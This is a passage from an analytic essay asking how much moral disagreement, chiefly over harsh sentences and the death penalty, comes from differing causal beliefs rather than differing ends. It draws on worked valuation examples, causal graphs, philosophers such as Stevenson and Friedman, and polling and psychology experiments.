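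| | Strong deterrence | Weak deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on desert | Anna: +1 | Bruno: −3 |
| Weight of 5 on desert | Clara: +6 | Dan: +2 |

Anna and Bruno want the same things but expect different results. They have a *causal disagreement*, a difference in verdict that would disappear if the parties had the same causal beliefs. Bruno and Dan have a *disagreement in ends*, a difference in verdict that would remain even then. They already expect the same results, so no study of deterrence would resolve their disagreement.

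Anna and Dan both support harsh sentences, although their causal beliefs and ends differ. As with the politician who changed her mind, the difference would show if deterrence were guaranteed regardless of the sentence. Harsh sentences would then be worth −4 to Anna and +1 to Dan.

### Swapping beliefs

We can find out what kind of disagreement two people have by asking each what they would conclude if the other's causal beliefs were true. Anna would then oppose harsh sentences (−3), and Bruno would support them (+1). Each reaches the other's original verdict, as any two people with the same ends would. Bruno and Dan already have the same causal beliefs, so their answers stay at −3 and +2.

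Bruno and Clara's disagreement is harder to classify. Bruno would reach +1 if he had Clara's beliefs and would join her in supporting harsh sentences, but Clara would still support them, at +2, if she had Bruno's beliefs. Their opposition would end if both came to believe in strong deterrence, but not if both came to doubt it. Whether we call this a causal disagreement depends on which beliefs they end up sharing. We can still divide the 9-point gap between their valuations into 4 points from beliefs and 5 from desert, whichever we swap first.

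That division isn't always possible. Suppose Elsa gives no weight to desert, weights victims at 20 instead of 10, and believes in strong deterrence. Harsh sentences raise the chance of fewer victims by 0.5, so to her they are worth 20 × 0.5 − 4 = +6. She is 9 points away from Bruno, just as Clara is. These are the valuations for each combination of their beliefs and weights:

| | Weak deterrence | Strong deterrence |
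|---|---|---|
| Victims weighted at 10 | −3 (Bruno) | +1 |
| Victims weighted at 20 | −2 | +6 (Elsa) |

If Bruno first adopts Elsa's beliefs, he moves from −3 to +1, so beliefs explain 4 of the 9 points and weights explain the other 5. If he first adopts her weight on victims, he moves only from −3 to −2, and adopting her beliefs then takes him to +6, so beliefs explain 8 points and weights explain 1. Neither order is more correct, because the two factors are multiplied together, as punishment and suffering are for the sterner retributivist. We could report 4 points for beliefs, 1 for weights and 4 for the combination, or average the two orders to get 6 for beliefs and 3 for weights, but the average is only a convention. So the question of how much of this disagreement is causal may have no single answer, even when we know exactly what both people believe and want.

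Bruno and Elsa would both support harsh sentences if they believed in strong deterrence, and both oppose them if they doubted it. The swap test therefore classes their disagreement as causal. But the test covers only those two sets of beliefs. If they both put the chance of deterrence at 0.625, midway between their current estimates, harsh sentences would raise the chance of fewer victims by 0.3. Harsh sentences would then be worth +2 to Elsa and −1 to Bruno, so they would vote on opposite sides despite having identical causal beliefs. It is therefore worth testing intermediate beliefs as well.

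As in the test for a mere means, the questioner can overlook a causal path from punishment to something the person values, such as keeping dangerous offenders off the streets. The person's answer can then look like a commitment to giving offenders what they deserve.

### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson draws a similar distinction in an essay he wrote in 1941, collected in *Facts and Values* (1963). People disagree *in belief* when their beliefs can't both be true. They disagree *in attitude* when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less. In either case, he adds, neither is content to leave the other's view alone. His example is a union that wants higher wages and a company that doesn't. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living or the company's profits, but they also disagree in attitude about the raise.

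Stevenson thought that attitudes dominate such arguments because they determine which beliefs are relevant and when the argument stops. The company may point out, truthfully, that wages were far lower fifty years ago, but the union will dismiss this because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the present wage. If the company agrees to the raise, the union will drop the subject of living costs, even if the two sides still disagree about them.

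People can disagree in attitude while sharing the same ends. Anna favors harsh sentences and Bruno opposes them, but only because they disagree in belief. Stevenson observed that attitudes often depend on beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. In his view, science can therefore settle an argument about values only to the extent that agreement in belief would produce agreement in attitude, and people usually don't know at the start of an argument whether it would.

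Stevenson also thought it logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs and still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats his example of a boy who accepts everything his mother says about the dangers of football and still wants to play. According to the same entry, he concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational solution.

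Stevenson's test of relevance is psychological, so it counts more information as relevant than a test based on a causal graph would. If Anna learned that a politician she despises also favours harsh sentences, she might well become less enthusiastic about them. The information would then be relevant by Stevenson's standard, but it gives her no reason to revise the +1, because it doesn't concern any causal path from harsh sentences to something she values for its own sake.

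The economist Milton Friedman was more hopeful about what science could settle. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966, first published in 1953), he suggested that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences. He thought that both sides of the minimum wage debate want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a minimum wage will reduce poverty by raising low pay, and opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. If he is right, they are like Anna and Bruno, and progress in economics could in principle reconcile them. Friedman contrasted such disagreements with differences in basic values, over which people "can ultimately only fight".

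Friedman limited his claim to economic policy and disinterested citizens, and presented it as an empirical judgment that evidence could overturn. He also accepted that people who agreed on a law's economic effects might still differ over its political or social ones. But even the minimum wage is a less clear example than he suggests. Suppose everyone agreed that a minimum wage would raise the pay of nine workers and put a tenth worker out of a job. Two people who both want to reduce poverty could still weigh the nine workers' gains against the tenth's loss differently. People who share a goal as vague as a "living wage", a phrase Friedman himself calls ambiguous, may not notice such differences until they agree on the predictions.

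### Disagreements that survive the facts

Philosophers have looked for moral disagreements that would persist even if people agreed on the facts, mainly because they might bear on *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a disagreement *radical* if it would persist in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Bruno and Dan's disagreement would be radical if neither had made any mistake of fact or reasoning.

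In 1954, the philosopher Richard Brandt published a study of the Hopi, a Native American people. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes, and that differences in their non-moral beliefs could not explain this. Brandt was in effect looking for pairs like Bruno and Dan. Some critics dispute his conclusion.

In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias offered a newer candidate for a moral disagreement that doesn't come from different factual beliefs, based on work by the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Certain kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic whites in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute this to a Southern "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders, in Scotland for example, and a herder known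 for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. Doris and Plakias tentatively argue that Northerners and Southerners would probably still disagree about such violence under ideal conditions, since neither side seems to be missing any facts.

Even if Cohen and Nisbett are right that people in herding societies first valued retaliation as a deterrent, the disagreement today may not be only about causal beliefs. A Southerner who still believes that a fierce reputation protects him may differ from a Northerner only in that belief. But if he thinks an insult deserves a blow even when nobody will ever hear of it, he has come to value retaliation as an end, and he and the Northerner disagree about ends. We would need to ask him whether he would still approve of retaliation if it protected nobody.

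Some realists reply that many moral disagreements are only apparent. People in one society accept polygamy and people in another reject it, but perhaps both apply the same principle to different conditions. The same can happen with sentencing. In the earlier case, harsh sentences deter more people where the police are effective, so to anyone with Anna's ends they are worth +2 in a district with effective police and −2 in one without. Two people with those ends might appear to contradict each other if each spoke only about their own district, even though they agree about both.

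Realists explain other disagreements by error or bias. Richard Boyd notes that moral disputes often rest on disagreement about non-moral facts. Thomas Nagel points to self-interest, which gives people a motive to resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do. David Brink blames a lack of systematic reflection. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because people have practised non-religious moral reasoning for only a short time.

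Of these explanations, Boyd's fits a causal graph best, because the non-moral facts in dispute are often facts about consequences. Brink's could apply even to Dan, who has no false beliefs about deterrence but may not have thought hard enough about whether anyone deserves to suffer. A causal model can't reveal that kind of mistake. Brink's explanation is also hard to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that descriptions of the right method of reflection are vague, and that philosophers dispute whether to use it at all. Unless someone specifies in advance how much reflection is enough, a realist can attribute any remaining disagreement to too little reflection.

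Enoch argues in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that disagreement does not undermine his "robust" form of moral realism. If he is right, either Bruno or Dan could be correct about desert even if no evidence or argument would ever persuade the other.

### Disputes about something other than causes

People also disagree about whose interests count, which acts are forbidden regardless of their results, and what a thing is. A modeller can represent some of these disputes, though incompletely, with arrows into the utility node.

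Disputes over whose interests count are the easiest to draw in a causal graph. Suppose a voter thinks that prisoners' suffering doesn't matter, so his graph has no arrow from S to U. If he weights victims at 10 and gives desert no weight, harsh sentences are worth +5 to him if deterrence is strong and +1 if it is weak. He will support them either way, as the graph predicts, but the graph doesn't show why he gives suffering no weight. One man may believe that criminals have forfeited their claim to sympathy, while another has never thought about prisoners. An argument about forfeiture might persuade the first man, while the second might change his mind after visiting a prison.

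A utility function that scores only results can't easily represent moral constraints on acts. Many people believe, for example, that a court must never knowingly punish an innocent person, even to prevent something worse. A modeller could add a variable for the number of innocent people whom courts knowingly punish and give it a weight of −1,000. But a judge who maximised this function would punish one innocent person whenever doing so would stop other courts from punishing two, which the constraint forbids.

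The modeller could instead count only the innocent people whom this judge punishes. That removes the trade between courts, but she would still punish one innocent person today to avoid punishing two next year. A large enough benefit would outweigh any finite weight, and with an infinite weight, the slightest risk of breaking the rule would decide every case. The simplest solution is to remove the forbidden act from the judge's options before calculating. This respects the constraint but leaves it out of the utility function, and the judge can't use the calculation to work out how sure of a defendant's guilt she needs to be.

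People can agree on every cause and every principle but disagree about what a thing is. Two people can agree about what an abortion does to a fetus, and agree that every person's life matters equally, but disagree about whether a fetus is a person. In a milder case from the prison example, two voters might both weight victims at 10 and agree about all the effects of drug dealing, but only one of them counts adult buyers as victims. The modeller can add a variable for harm to buyers, with an arrow into only that voter's utility node. The graph will then predict their votes, but it represents them as having different ends, whereas they would say that they care equally about victims and disagree about who is one. Because the graph leaves out the principle they share, it also leaves out the arguments they would use on each other, such as comparing a drug buyer with the customer of a fraudulent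 investment scheme.

The two voters could mean different things by "victim" and still have a real dispute, not just a verbal one, since much may depend on whom the law treats as a victim. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics*, question the common argument that people who genuinely disagree must mean the same thing by their words.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam held that value judgments and matters of fact are entangled, with no sharp line between them (Faerna 2008, *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*). For example, calling a prison sentence "harsh" can already be a criticism. A modeller can avoid this problem by writing "ten years instead of five", but it is less clear how to replace "cruel" or "victim" without losing something the speaker meant. Where no replacement works, the swap test can't be carried out, because a person can't adopt another's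 beliefs and keep her own ends if those beliefs already contain some of the other's values.

### When different graphs fit the same data

A disagreement can persist even when it is purely about causes. Sometimes nobody tests the beliefs in question, as with the Aition and their ritual. In other cases, the parties have plenty of data, but it is consistent with both sides' beliefs.

Suppose half of all districts sentence harshly, and let D now mean that would-be offenders hold back, for whatever reason. Anna believes her original graph, P → D → V. Felix shares Anna's ends but thinks courts have time to pursue each case to the maximum where offenders hold back, so his graph is P ← D → V. He believes offenders hold back in 56.25% of districts, and that courts sentence harshly in seven ninths of those districts and one seventh of the rest.

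Under both graphs, offenders hold back in 87.5% of harsh districts and 25% of the others, and 80% of harsh districts and 30% of the others have fewer victims. The graphs give the same frequency for every combination of the three variables, so no survey of these variables, however large, could show which graph is right. Yet harsh sentences are worth +1 to Anna and −4 to Felix, who thinks they bring only suffering.

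As *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* explains, such graphs belong to one *Markov equivalence class*, meaning they imply the same independences. In both graphs, once we know whether offenders hold back, we learn nothing more about victims from sentences. Observed independences can rule out some other graphs, such as one where two independent causes share an effect, but they can't separate Anna's graph from Felix's. To do that, a government could impose harsh sentences in randomly chosen districts, or researchers could find out whether the harsh sentences or the restraint came first.

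Friedman wrote more generally that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many do, and that the choice between them is to some extent arbitrary. Economists can seldom run controlled experiments, so failed hypotheses are rarely "downed for good". He complained that each new inflation brought fresh denials that growth in the money supply had caused it. His optimism about policy disputes is therefore less justified in practice. The disputes may well rest on different predictions, but economists won't necessarily settle them soon.

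New evidence can also push people further apart, even when each reasons sensibly from what they already believed. In an example from *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, two voters learn that a candidate has won an election. Both think any fraud would have been in her favour. The voter who expected her to have majority support now has less reason to suspect fraud, since her popularity explains the result. The voter who thought most people opposed her now has more reason to suspect it.

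Selective facts can mislead even when all of them are true. The same review describes a model by Burkovskaya and Starkov in which a worker believes that a higher salary leads to more education. In reality, intelligence causes both, but he hasn't considered it. Someone who wants to change his mind tells him, correctly, that experience is correlated with salary but not with education. Only one causal graph of these three variables fits what he now knows, and in it education and experience each raise salary. He therefore reverses his belief about education and salary, but the new belief is also false.

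### Choosing between causal stories

People in these examples try to work out which graph is true, whereas *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) assumes that people are drawn to hopeful stories. Everyone in the model has the same preferences and access to the same accurate statistics. A *narrative* is a causal graph that connects a policy to an outcome, often through a third variable, and it determines which correlations people look at and how they combine them. The public adopts the pairing of narrative and policy with the highest expected benefit according to that narrative, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the policy it would otherwise prefer. Eliaz and Spiegler defend this assumption by arguing that a single voter has little influence over policy, so false hope does the voter almost no harm.

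The 2018 working-paper version by Eliaz and Spiegler works through an example about a hostile foreign regime. A government can be hawkish or dovish towards it. In fact, the policy makes no difference, and the regime falls half the time either way. Nationalism in the rival country is strong almost only when the policy is hawkish and the regime survives. If half of 100 past cases were hawkish, the record looks like this:

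| Policy | Regime | Nationalism | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Falls | Weak | 25 |
| Hawkish | Survives | Strong | 25 |
| Dovish | Falls | Weak | 25 |
| Dovish | Survives | Weak | 25 |

In the doves' story, policy affects nationalism, which in turn affects whether the regime falls. The regime fell in 50 of the 75 cases with weak nationalism and in none of the others. Nationalism was always weak under a dovish policy, so under this story, the regime has a 2/3 chance of falling if the policy is dovish. Nationalism was weak only half the time under a hawkish policy, so the chance with that policy is 1/3.

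In the hawks' story, policy → regime ← nationalism, weak nationalism is an opportunity that arises independently of policy. Nationalism was weak in 75 of the 100 cases, and whenever a hawkish policy coincided with weak nationalism, the regime fell. Under this story, a hawkish policy therefore has a 3/4 chance of success. A dovish policy succeeded in only half the cases with weak nationalism, so its chance is 3/8. (In the model, a dovish policy's chance is close to zero when nationalism is strong, though the two almost never occur together.) The story is mistaken because nationalism is weak less often under a hawkish policy.

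Each story becomes less attractive as the policy it supports becomes more common. More hawkish policy means more cases of strong nationalism, so the hawks' "opportunity" looks rarer. Hawks then expect less success from their policy, while doves expect more from theirs. The two stories are equally attractive when about 59% of policy is hawkish. At that point, each story implies a 71% chance of success for the policy it supports and 35% for the other. Neither story can displace the other, so the public stays divided or swings between them. A similar pair of stories could arise about harsh sentences, crime and resentment of the police.

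The data behind each story contradict the other story. The hawks' figures show that policy and outcome are still related when nationalism is held fixed, which the doves' graph rules out. The doves' figures show that nationalism varies with policy, which the hawks' graph rules out. But Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that someone who noticed this might decide that all such stories are wrong and keep the one that feels more hopeful.

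It isn't clear how many people choose beliefs this way. *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023) uses a version of the model to explain why people switched between believing and doubting that precautions curb the spread of a virus. But *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* reports an experiment in which most participants chose for the worst case instead of the best. The model still shows that a political division can last even when both sides want the same ends. Under the swap test, the disagreement between the hawks and doves would count as purely causal, yet more of the same data would not end it.

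Wishful thinking also complicates the test when ends do differ. Friedman warned that people are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit their values. Clara wants offenders to get what they deserve, and she may find it comforting to believe that punishing them also protects people. If that is why she believes in strong deterrence, the 4 points of difference between her and Bruno that are due to beliefs are also partly due to her view of desert. Evidence about deterrence may then do little to change her mind, although she would value harsh sentences less if it did, as the swap test implies.

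## How much moral disagreement in fact rests on causal beliefs?

Clara may believe that prisons deter crime partly because she wants offenders to get what they deserve. Researchers have studied whether causal beliefs influence real people's moral verdicts, and whether the influence also runs the other way. The death penalty is a convenient case for studying both, because its supporters often make a causal claim (executions deter murder) as well as a moral one (murderers deserve to die), and researchers can ask about each separately in a survey.

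### The death penalty in opinion polls

Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 US adults from July 2026. The survey found that 66% favoured the death penalty for murder, but only 39% said that it deters serious crime. Even if everyone who believes in deterrence supports the penalty, at least 27% of adults, or about four in ten supporters, favour it without that belief. They resemble Dan, who doubts that harsh sentences deter many people but favours them anyway. Among Democrats, 51% favour the penalty and 25% say it deters, so at least half of the Democrats who support it do so without believing that it deters.

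This doesn't make them retributivists. In the same survey, 68% called the death penalty morally justified for a crime like murder, but someone can think this because of the penalty's results, for example because a dead murderer can't kill again. We also can't tell from the survey whether people who do believe in deterrence support the penalty for that reason.

Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, asked about this more directly in a survey of 500 northern California residents, of whom 58.8% supported the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and the rest were undecided. Respondents said their attitude would stay the same if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. This question works like the swap test, and by that test most of the disagreement was about ends, or at least about something other than deterrence.

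National polls from the same period give a more mixed answer. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Radelet and Akers, 1996) reports that Gallup found 70% support for the death penalty in 1986, which fell to 51% when people were asked to suppose that new evidence proved it had no deterrent effect. In 1991, the same supposition reduced support from 76% to 52%. Radelet and Akers conclude that belief in deterrence is a major reason for public support. But if nobody moved the other way, these figures imply that the belief was decisive for 27% of supporters in 1986 and 32% in 1991, and that the rest would have supported the death penalty without it.

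These shares are rough, because people were predicting their own reactions to evidence they hadn't seen. A supporter may not take the supposition seriously, or may want to appear principled. A yes-or-no question also misses anyone who, like the retributivist, would value the policy less but still support it. Belief in deterrence probably matters to some people whose position doesn't depend on it.

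Support for the death penalty also depends on causal beliefs about the alternative to execution. Radelet and Akers note that people often wrongly think a murderer who escapes execution will be free after a short prison sentence. Someone who thinks this is comparing execution with early release. When Gallup offered life imprisonment without parole as the alternative in 1991, support fell from 76% to 53%, almost as far as it fell when people imagined there was no deterrence. We can't add the two falls, because the same people may account for both.

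Changes in polls over time don't show how much support for the death penalty depends on the belief that it is a deterrent. In the mid-1980s, just over 60% of Gallup's respondents held that belief, compared with 39% of Pew's in 2026. Pew's figure for support, 66%, has hardly changed from the 1986 level, which would suggest that the belief matters little. But the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion About Death Penalty* reports that Gallup found only 49% support in October 2026, which would mean that support and belief had fallen by about the same amount. Much of the gap between the two polls may come from their methods. When Pew ran telephone and online surveys at nearly the same times in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, which is how Gallup collects its figures. Even if support and belief did fall together, that wouldn't show whether one caused the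 other.

### Giving people the evidence

Experimenters have also tested whether information about deterrence changes people's support for the death penalty. *Social-Psychological Processes Underlying Attitudes Toward Legal Punishment* (Vidmar and Miller, 1980) describes an early experiment by Sarat and Vidmar, which tested Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall's claim that most Americans would oppose the death penalty if they knew how little it deterred. The experimenters gave three groups of adults arguments and findings about the penalty's usefulness, its humanity, or both. Information about usefulness reduced support, but information about humanity did not. This is fairly direct evidence that causal beliefs affect moral verdicts, and it suggests that people may underestimate how far evidence would change their views.

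In a more recent experiment, reported in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019) compared facts with moral argument. They recruited 504 people online and analysed the answers of the 405 who passed their attention checks. Each participant read either statistics or moral arguments about deterrence, cost and retribution. The statistics included the proportion of experts who reject the deterrence claim. The moral arguments were that common reasons for supporting the death penalty conflict with people's other attitudes. One was that people don't generally think money should decide whether somebody lives, so the supposed cheapness of executions is a poor reason for them.

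Participants rated their agreement with three statements in favour of the death penalty on a seven-point scale, before and after reading. Average agreement fell by 0.68 points in the statistics group and 0.25 in the other. The statistics group also ended with lower overall support. The statistics changed views about deterrence, cost and the death penalty in general more than views about retribution. A causal model would predict this pattern, because information about deterrence should change the value of executions as a means but not any value they have as deserved punishment.

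The experiment can't isolate deterrence, however, because everyone read about all three topics. In an unplanned analysis, beliefs about cost predicted support better than beliefs about deterrence or the desire for retribution, which surprised Miske and colleagues. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so some of the fall may reflect participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted to hear.

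It is also hard to call such an experiment a correction when the research doesn't settle the causal question. In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that studies since 1976 provide no evidence for or against an effect of the death penalty on homicide rates (National Academies, *Current Research Not Sufficient to Assess Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty*, 2012). Experts often sound surer. When Radelet and Akers wrote to 70 current and former presidents of three academic societies for criminology and law, 84% of the 67 who replied said that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate. But a failure to show that executions deter isn't proof that they don't. If the committee is right, two people with the same ends can read all the research and still differ about deterrence without either making a mistake that an experimenter could correct.

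### Choosing a sentence

Asking people what would change their minds assumes they know why they hold a view. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, instead inferred people's motives from the punishments they chose. In the first of three studies, 336 Princeton students read about a crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. The researchers varied how much the offender deserved punishment by making either the crime or the reason for it worse. They also varied how hard such crimes are to detect and how much publicity the sentence would receive, both of which should matter for deterrence.

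A would-be offender may weight the penalty by the chance of getting caught. Ten years in prison with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught is an expected penalty of one year, and so is two years with a one-in-two chance. Someone who sentences purely to deter should therefore give longer sentences for crimes that are hard to detect.

The students' average punishment rating rose from 4.1 to 5.4 when the offender deserved more punishment, but neither the difficulty of detecting the crime nor publicity made a measurable difference. A second study of 329 students used stronger contrasts and found the same pattern, with averages of 2.9 and 5.0, even though the students had noticed how hard the crime was to detect. In a third study, 351 students said they supported both deterrence and desert as philosophies of punishment. They also wanted a company to spend more on preventing future embezzlement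 than on catching the culprit. Yet their sentences again depended only on what the offender deserved.

These studies test something narrower than the link from causal belief to verdict, since the researchers did not change anyone's belief about whether punishment deters. The seriousness of a crime also doesn't cleanly separate desert from deterrence as motives for punishing. Preventing a more harmful crime does more good, so a deterrence supporter also has reason to punish toxic dumping more heavily than embezzlement. The offender's motive is a better test, because the company loses the same money whether an embezzler gambles it away or passes it to underpaid factory workers. In the version of the first study that varied the motive, the average rose from 3.7 for the generous embezzler to 4.5 for the selfish one. The third study also varied only the motive, and the average rose from 5.3 to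 6.7. Desert therefore seems to matter in its own right.

The lack of any effect of detection is weaker evidence. In the second study, 96 students sentenced the same offender again after reading that deterrence requires heavier penalties for crimes that are unlikely to be caught. They raised their ratings from 3.8 to 4.8 on average, regardless of how hard the crime was to detect. If people overlook detection even when they are trying to deter, overlooking it at other times doesn't show that they don't care about deterrence. The size of the sentences is more informative. When the same students tried to give the offender what he deserved, they averaged 3.7, almost exactly what they had chosen without instructions.

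Harsh sentences might also protect people by keeping dangerous offenders off the streets, an effect the deterrence studies don't cover. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) reports two experiments that varied the offender's risk of committing similar crimes again. Participants gave longer sentences for more serious offences but took no account of this risk. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, used nationally representative samples instead of students and found that people support laws based on deterrence in the abstract but reject the consequences of those laws.

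Many people who defend harsh sentences as a deterrent may therefore be closer to Clara than to Anna, at least when they judge a particular offender. But a person can care about desert when sentencing an embezzler and about crime rates when voting, and these experiments mostly concern sentencing. Causal beliefs can also affect sentences in unexpected ways. Vidmar and Miller cite research suggesting that liberal judges sometimes punish minor or juvenile offences more severely than conservative judges do, because they believe that punishment corrects the offender.

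### Taxes, immigration and vaccines

*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998) found that economists' values predicted their positions on policy better than their estimates of relevant effects did. Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading US research universities. They asked for opinions on policy proposals, for values such as how to weigh efficiency against equality, and for numerical estimates such as how far a higher minimum wage reduces teenage employment. The estimates varied widely. The finding gives some reason to doubt Friedman's expectation that agreement about consequences would settle most arguments over economic policy, since economists should be the people most likely to prove him right.

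This counts against Friedman, though this kind of comparison is biased towards finding that values matter more. A single estimate covers only a small part of what an economist believes about a policy, and may measure even that part poorly. But an economist's answer to a question about redistribution is nearly a verdict on the policy itself.

Stefanie Stantcheva's *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021) used large surveys to study how ordinary Americans reason about taxes. She separated beliefs about efficiency, such as whether high taxes discourage work, from views about who gains and what is fair. Support for progressive taxes depended more on views about fairness and the benefits of redistribution than on beliefs about efficiency. She also showed short instructional videos to randomly chosen respondents, and found that a video about the benefits of redistribution increased support for progressive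 taxes, while one about efficiency costs alone had little effect.

Her distinction differs from the one between causal beliefs and ends, because whether a tax makes poor families better off is as much a causal question as whether it makes rich people work less. The videos therefore suggest that people respond more to beliefs about effects they care about, not that causal beliefs are unimportant.

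*Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (March 2025) likewise concludes that factual knowledge has limited influence on support for climate policy and that existing ideology matters more. But knowing a policy's details is different from having a view about its effects. Ideology here meant a preference for pro-environmental policies, which is close to the support it is meant to explain.

Correcting a false belief is a stronger test than comparing people who already differ. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin report seven survey experiments carried out over 11 years. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. Accurate figures reduced these estimates but did little to change attitudes to immigration. Because the estimates fell, the result can't be explained by people ignoring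 the correction.

The correction may have targeted the wrong belief. It concerned how many immigrants there are now, whereas an argument over admitting more is about what effects the newcomers would have. Suppose a man opposes immigration because he thinks each new arrival lowers his wages. If he learns that there are half as many immigrants as he thought, he can still believe that the next one will lower his wages, and so still oppose immigration.

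Changing one belief can affect a person's attitudes more than changing another. In *Countering Antivaccination Attitudes* (2015), Zachary Horne and colleagues found that information about the dangers of diseases such as measles improved attitudes to vaccination more than trying to refute myths about vaccines did. A vaccine is worth having only if the disease it prevents is bad, so a parent who learns that measles is worse than she thought has reason to value the vaccine more, even if she has learned nothing new about vaccines.

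Derek Powell, Kara Weisman and Ellen Markman developed this into a general method in *Modeling and Leveraging Intuitive Theories to Improve Vaccine Attitudes* (2023). Across five surveys with a total of 3,196 participants, they mapped how people's beliefs about childhood vaccination depend on one another. They used the map to predict how changing one belief would affect the others, and to design a message that encouraged vaccination. This is among the best evidence that verdicts depend on causal beliefs as they would in a causal graph. But vaccination is a favourable case, because nearly all parents want healthy children, so they disagree mainly about causes.

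### Wrongs that are supposed to be harmless

Some psychologists have looked for moral judgments that don't depend on beliefs about consequences. Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that apparently hurt nobody. In one story a woman cleans her toilet with a flag, and in another a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal taste, but most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong. Among these other participants, emotional reactions predicted the judgments better than beliefs about harm did.

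In a graph of these verdicts, the act itself would have an arrow to the utility node, as punishment does for the retributivist. But this assumes that the participants accepted that the act was harmless. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman question that assumption in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They studied a later and better-known story of Haidt's, in which a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. People who condemn the pair often struggle to say why, and Haidt took this as a sign that their verdict came from feelings. Royzman and colleagues found that participants tended to doubt that the siblings were unharmed.

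The researcher's story had removed the causal links between the act and its bad effects, but the participants still assumed those links. They may have been right to doubt the story, since two real siblings couldn't be sure in advance that nobody would suffer.

Once Royzman and colleagues took account of participants' beliefs about harm and about moral norms, the number of people who condemned the siblings without any reason was not significantly different from zero. The reasons were not necessarily all causal, since a person who thinks incest is wrong whatever its results has a reason about ends. The study undermines the claim that people condemn these acts for no reason, and it shows that telling participants an act was harmless doesn't ensure that they believe it. It is harder to say how many people would still condemn the siblings if they were convinced that no harm could follow.

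It is also possible that some participants believed in the harm because they had already condemned the act, in which case their verdict caused their doubts about the story.

### From verdict to belief

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, 1979), the best-known study of this reverse link, also concerns the death penalty. Its participants were 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies of deterrence, one appearing to show that executions prevent murders and the other that they don't. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for half the students, so that neither result always came with the better method. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. By the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and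 opponents said they had become less favourable.

If this were typical, evidence about consequences would seldom settle a moral disagreement and would often make it worse. Later results are less discouraging. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock report that three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty found no evidence that information against people's views strengthened those views. Miske and colleagues tested whether the advantage of statistics over moral argument depended on participants' prior beliefs, and allowing for such a dependence didn't improve their predictions.

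These findings don't rule out bias in how people judge evidence. A supporter can find fault with an unwelcome study, give it less weight than an opponent would, and still move a little in its direction. Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed, and people may report a change because they feel more confident after reading something they agree with. So far, biased reading of studies seems much better established than the idea that contrary evidence generally drives people further apart.

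Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested the reverse link, from moral judgment to factual belief, more cleanly than Lord and colleagues because they didn't give people evidence to interpret. In *What Dilemma? Moral Evaluation Shapes Factual Belief* (2013), they first found that the more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it, in both artificial dilemmas and real policies. Then they gave people essays arguing that the death penalty was inherently moral or inherently immoral. Readers changed their beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks, even though the essays didn't mention either.

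Someone who decides that a policy is wrong can apparently come to believe that it also works badly, without learning anything about how it works. If she believed both that executions are wrong and that each one saves several lives, she would have to decide which mattered more. She no longer faces that choice once she believes that executions save nobody.

Thirty years earlier, Ellsworth and Ross had noticed a related pattern. Their respondents tended to endorse every reason that favoured their own side, which suggested that their attitude to the death penalty was not based on considered beliefs. In one result that Radelet and Akers quote from that survey, 82% of supporters but only 3.1% of opponents agreed that the country needs the death penalty to show criminals that it is serious about crime. A gap that wide would be surprising if people had worked out whether executions deter crime before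 forming a view about them.

Either side of a debate can find support in published research, and politicians can pick the studies that suit them without having read them. In 1975, the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution between 1933 and 1969 had prevented eight murders, and one of his students later put the number at about 18. According to Radelet and Akers, other scholars strongly criticised both estimates, but supporters of the death penalty kept citing them.

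### Why correlations between beliefs and verdicts are hard to read

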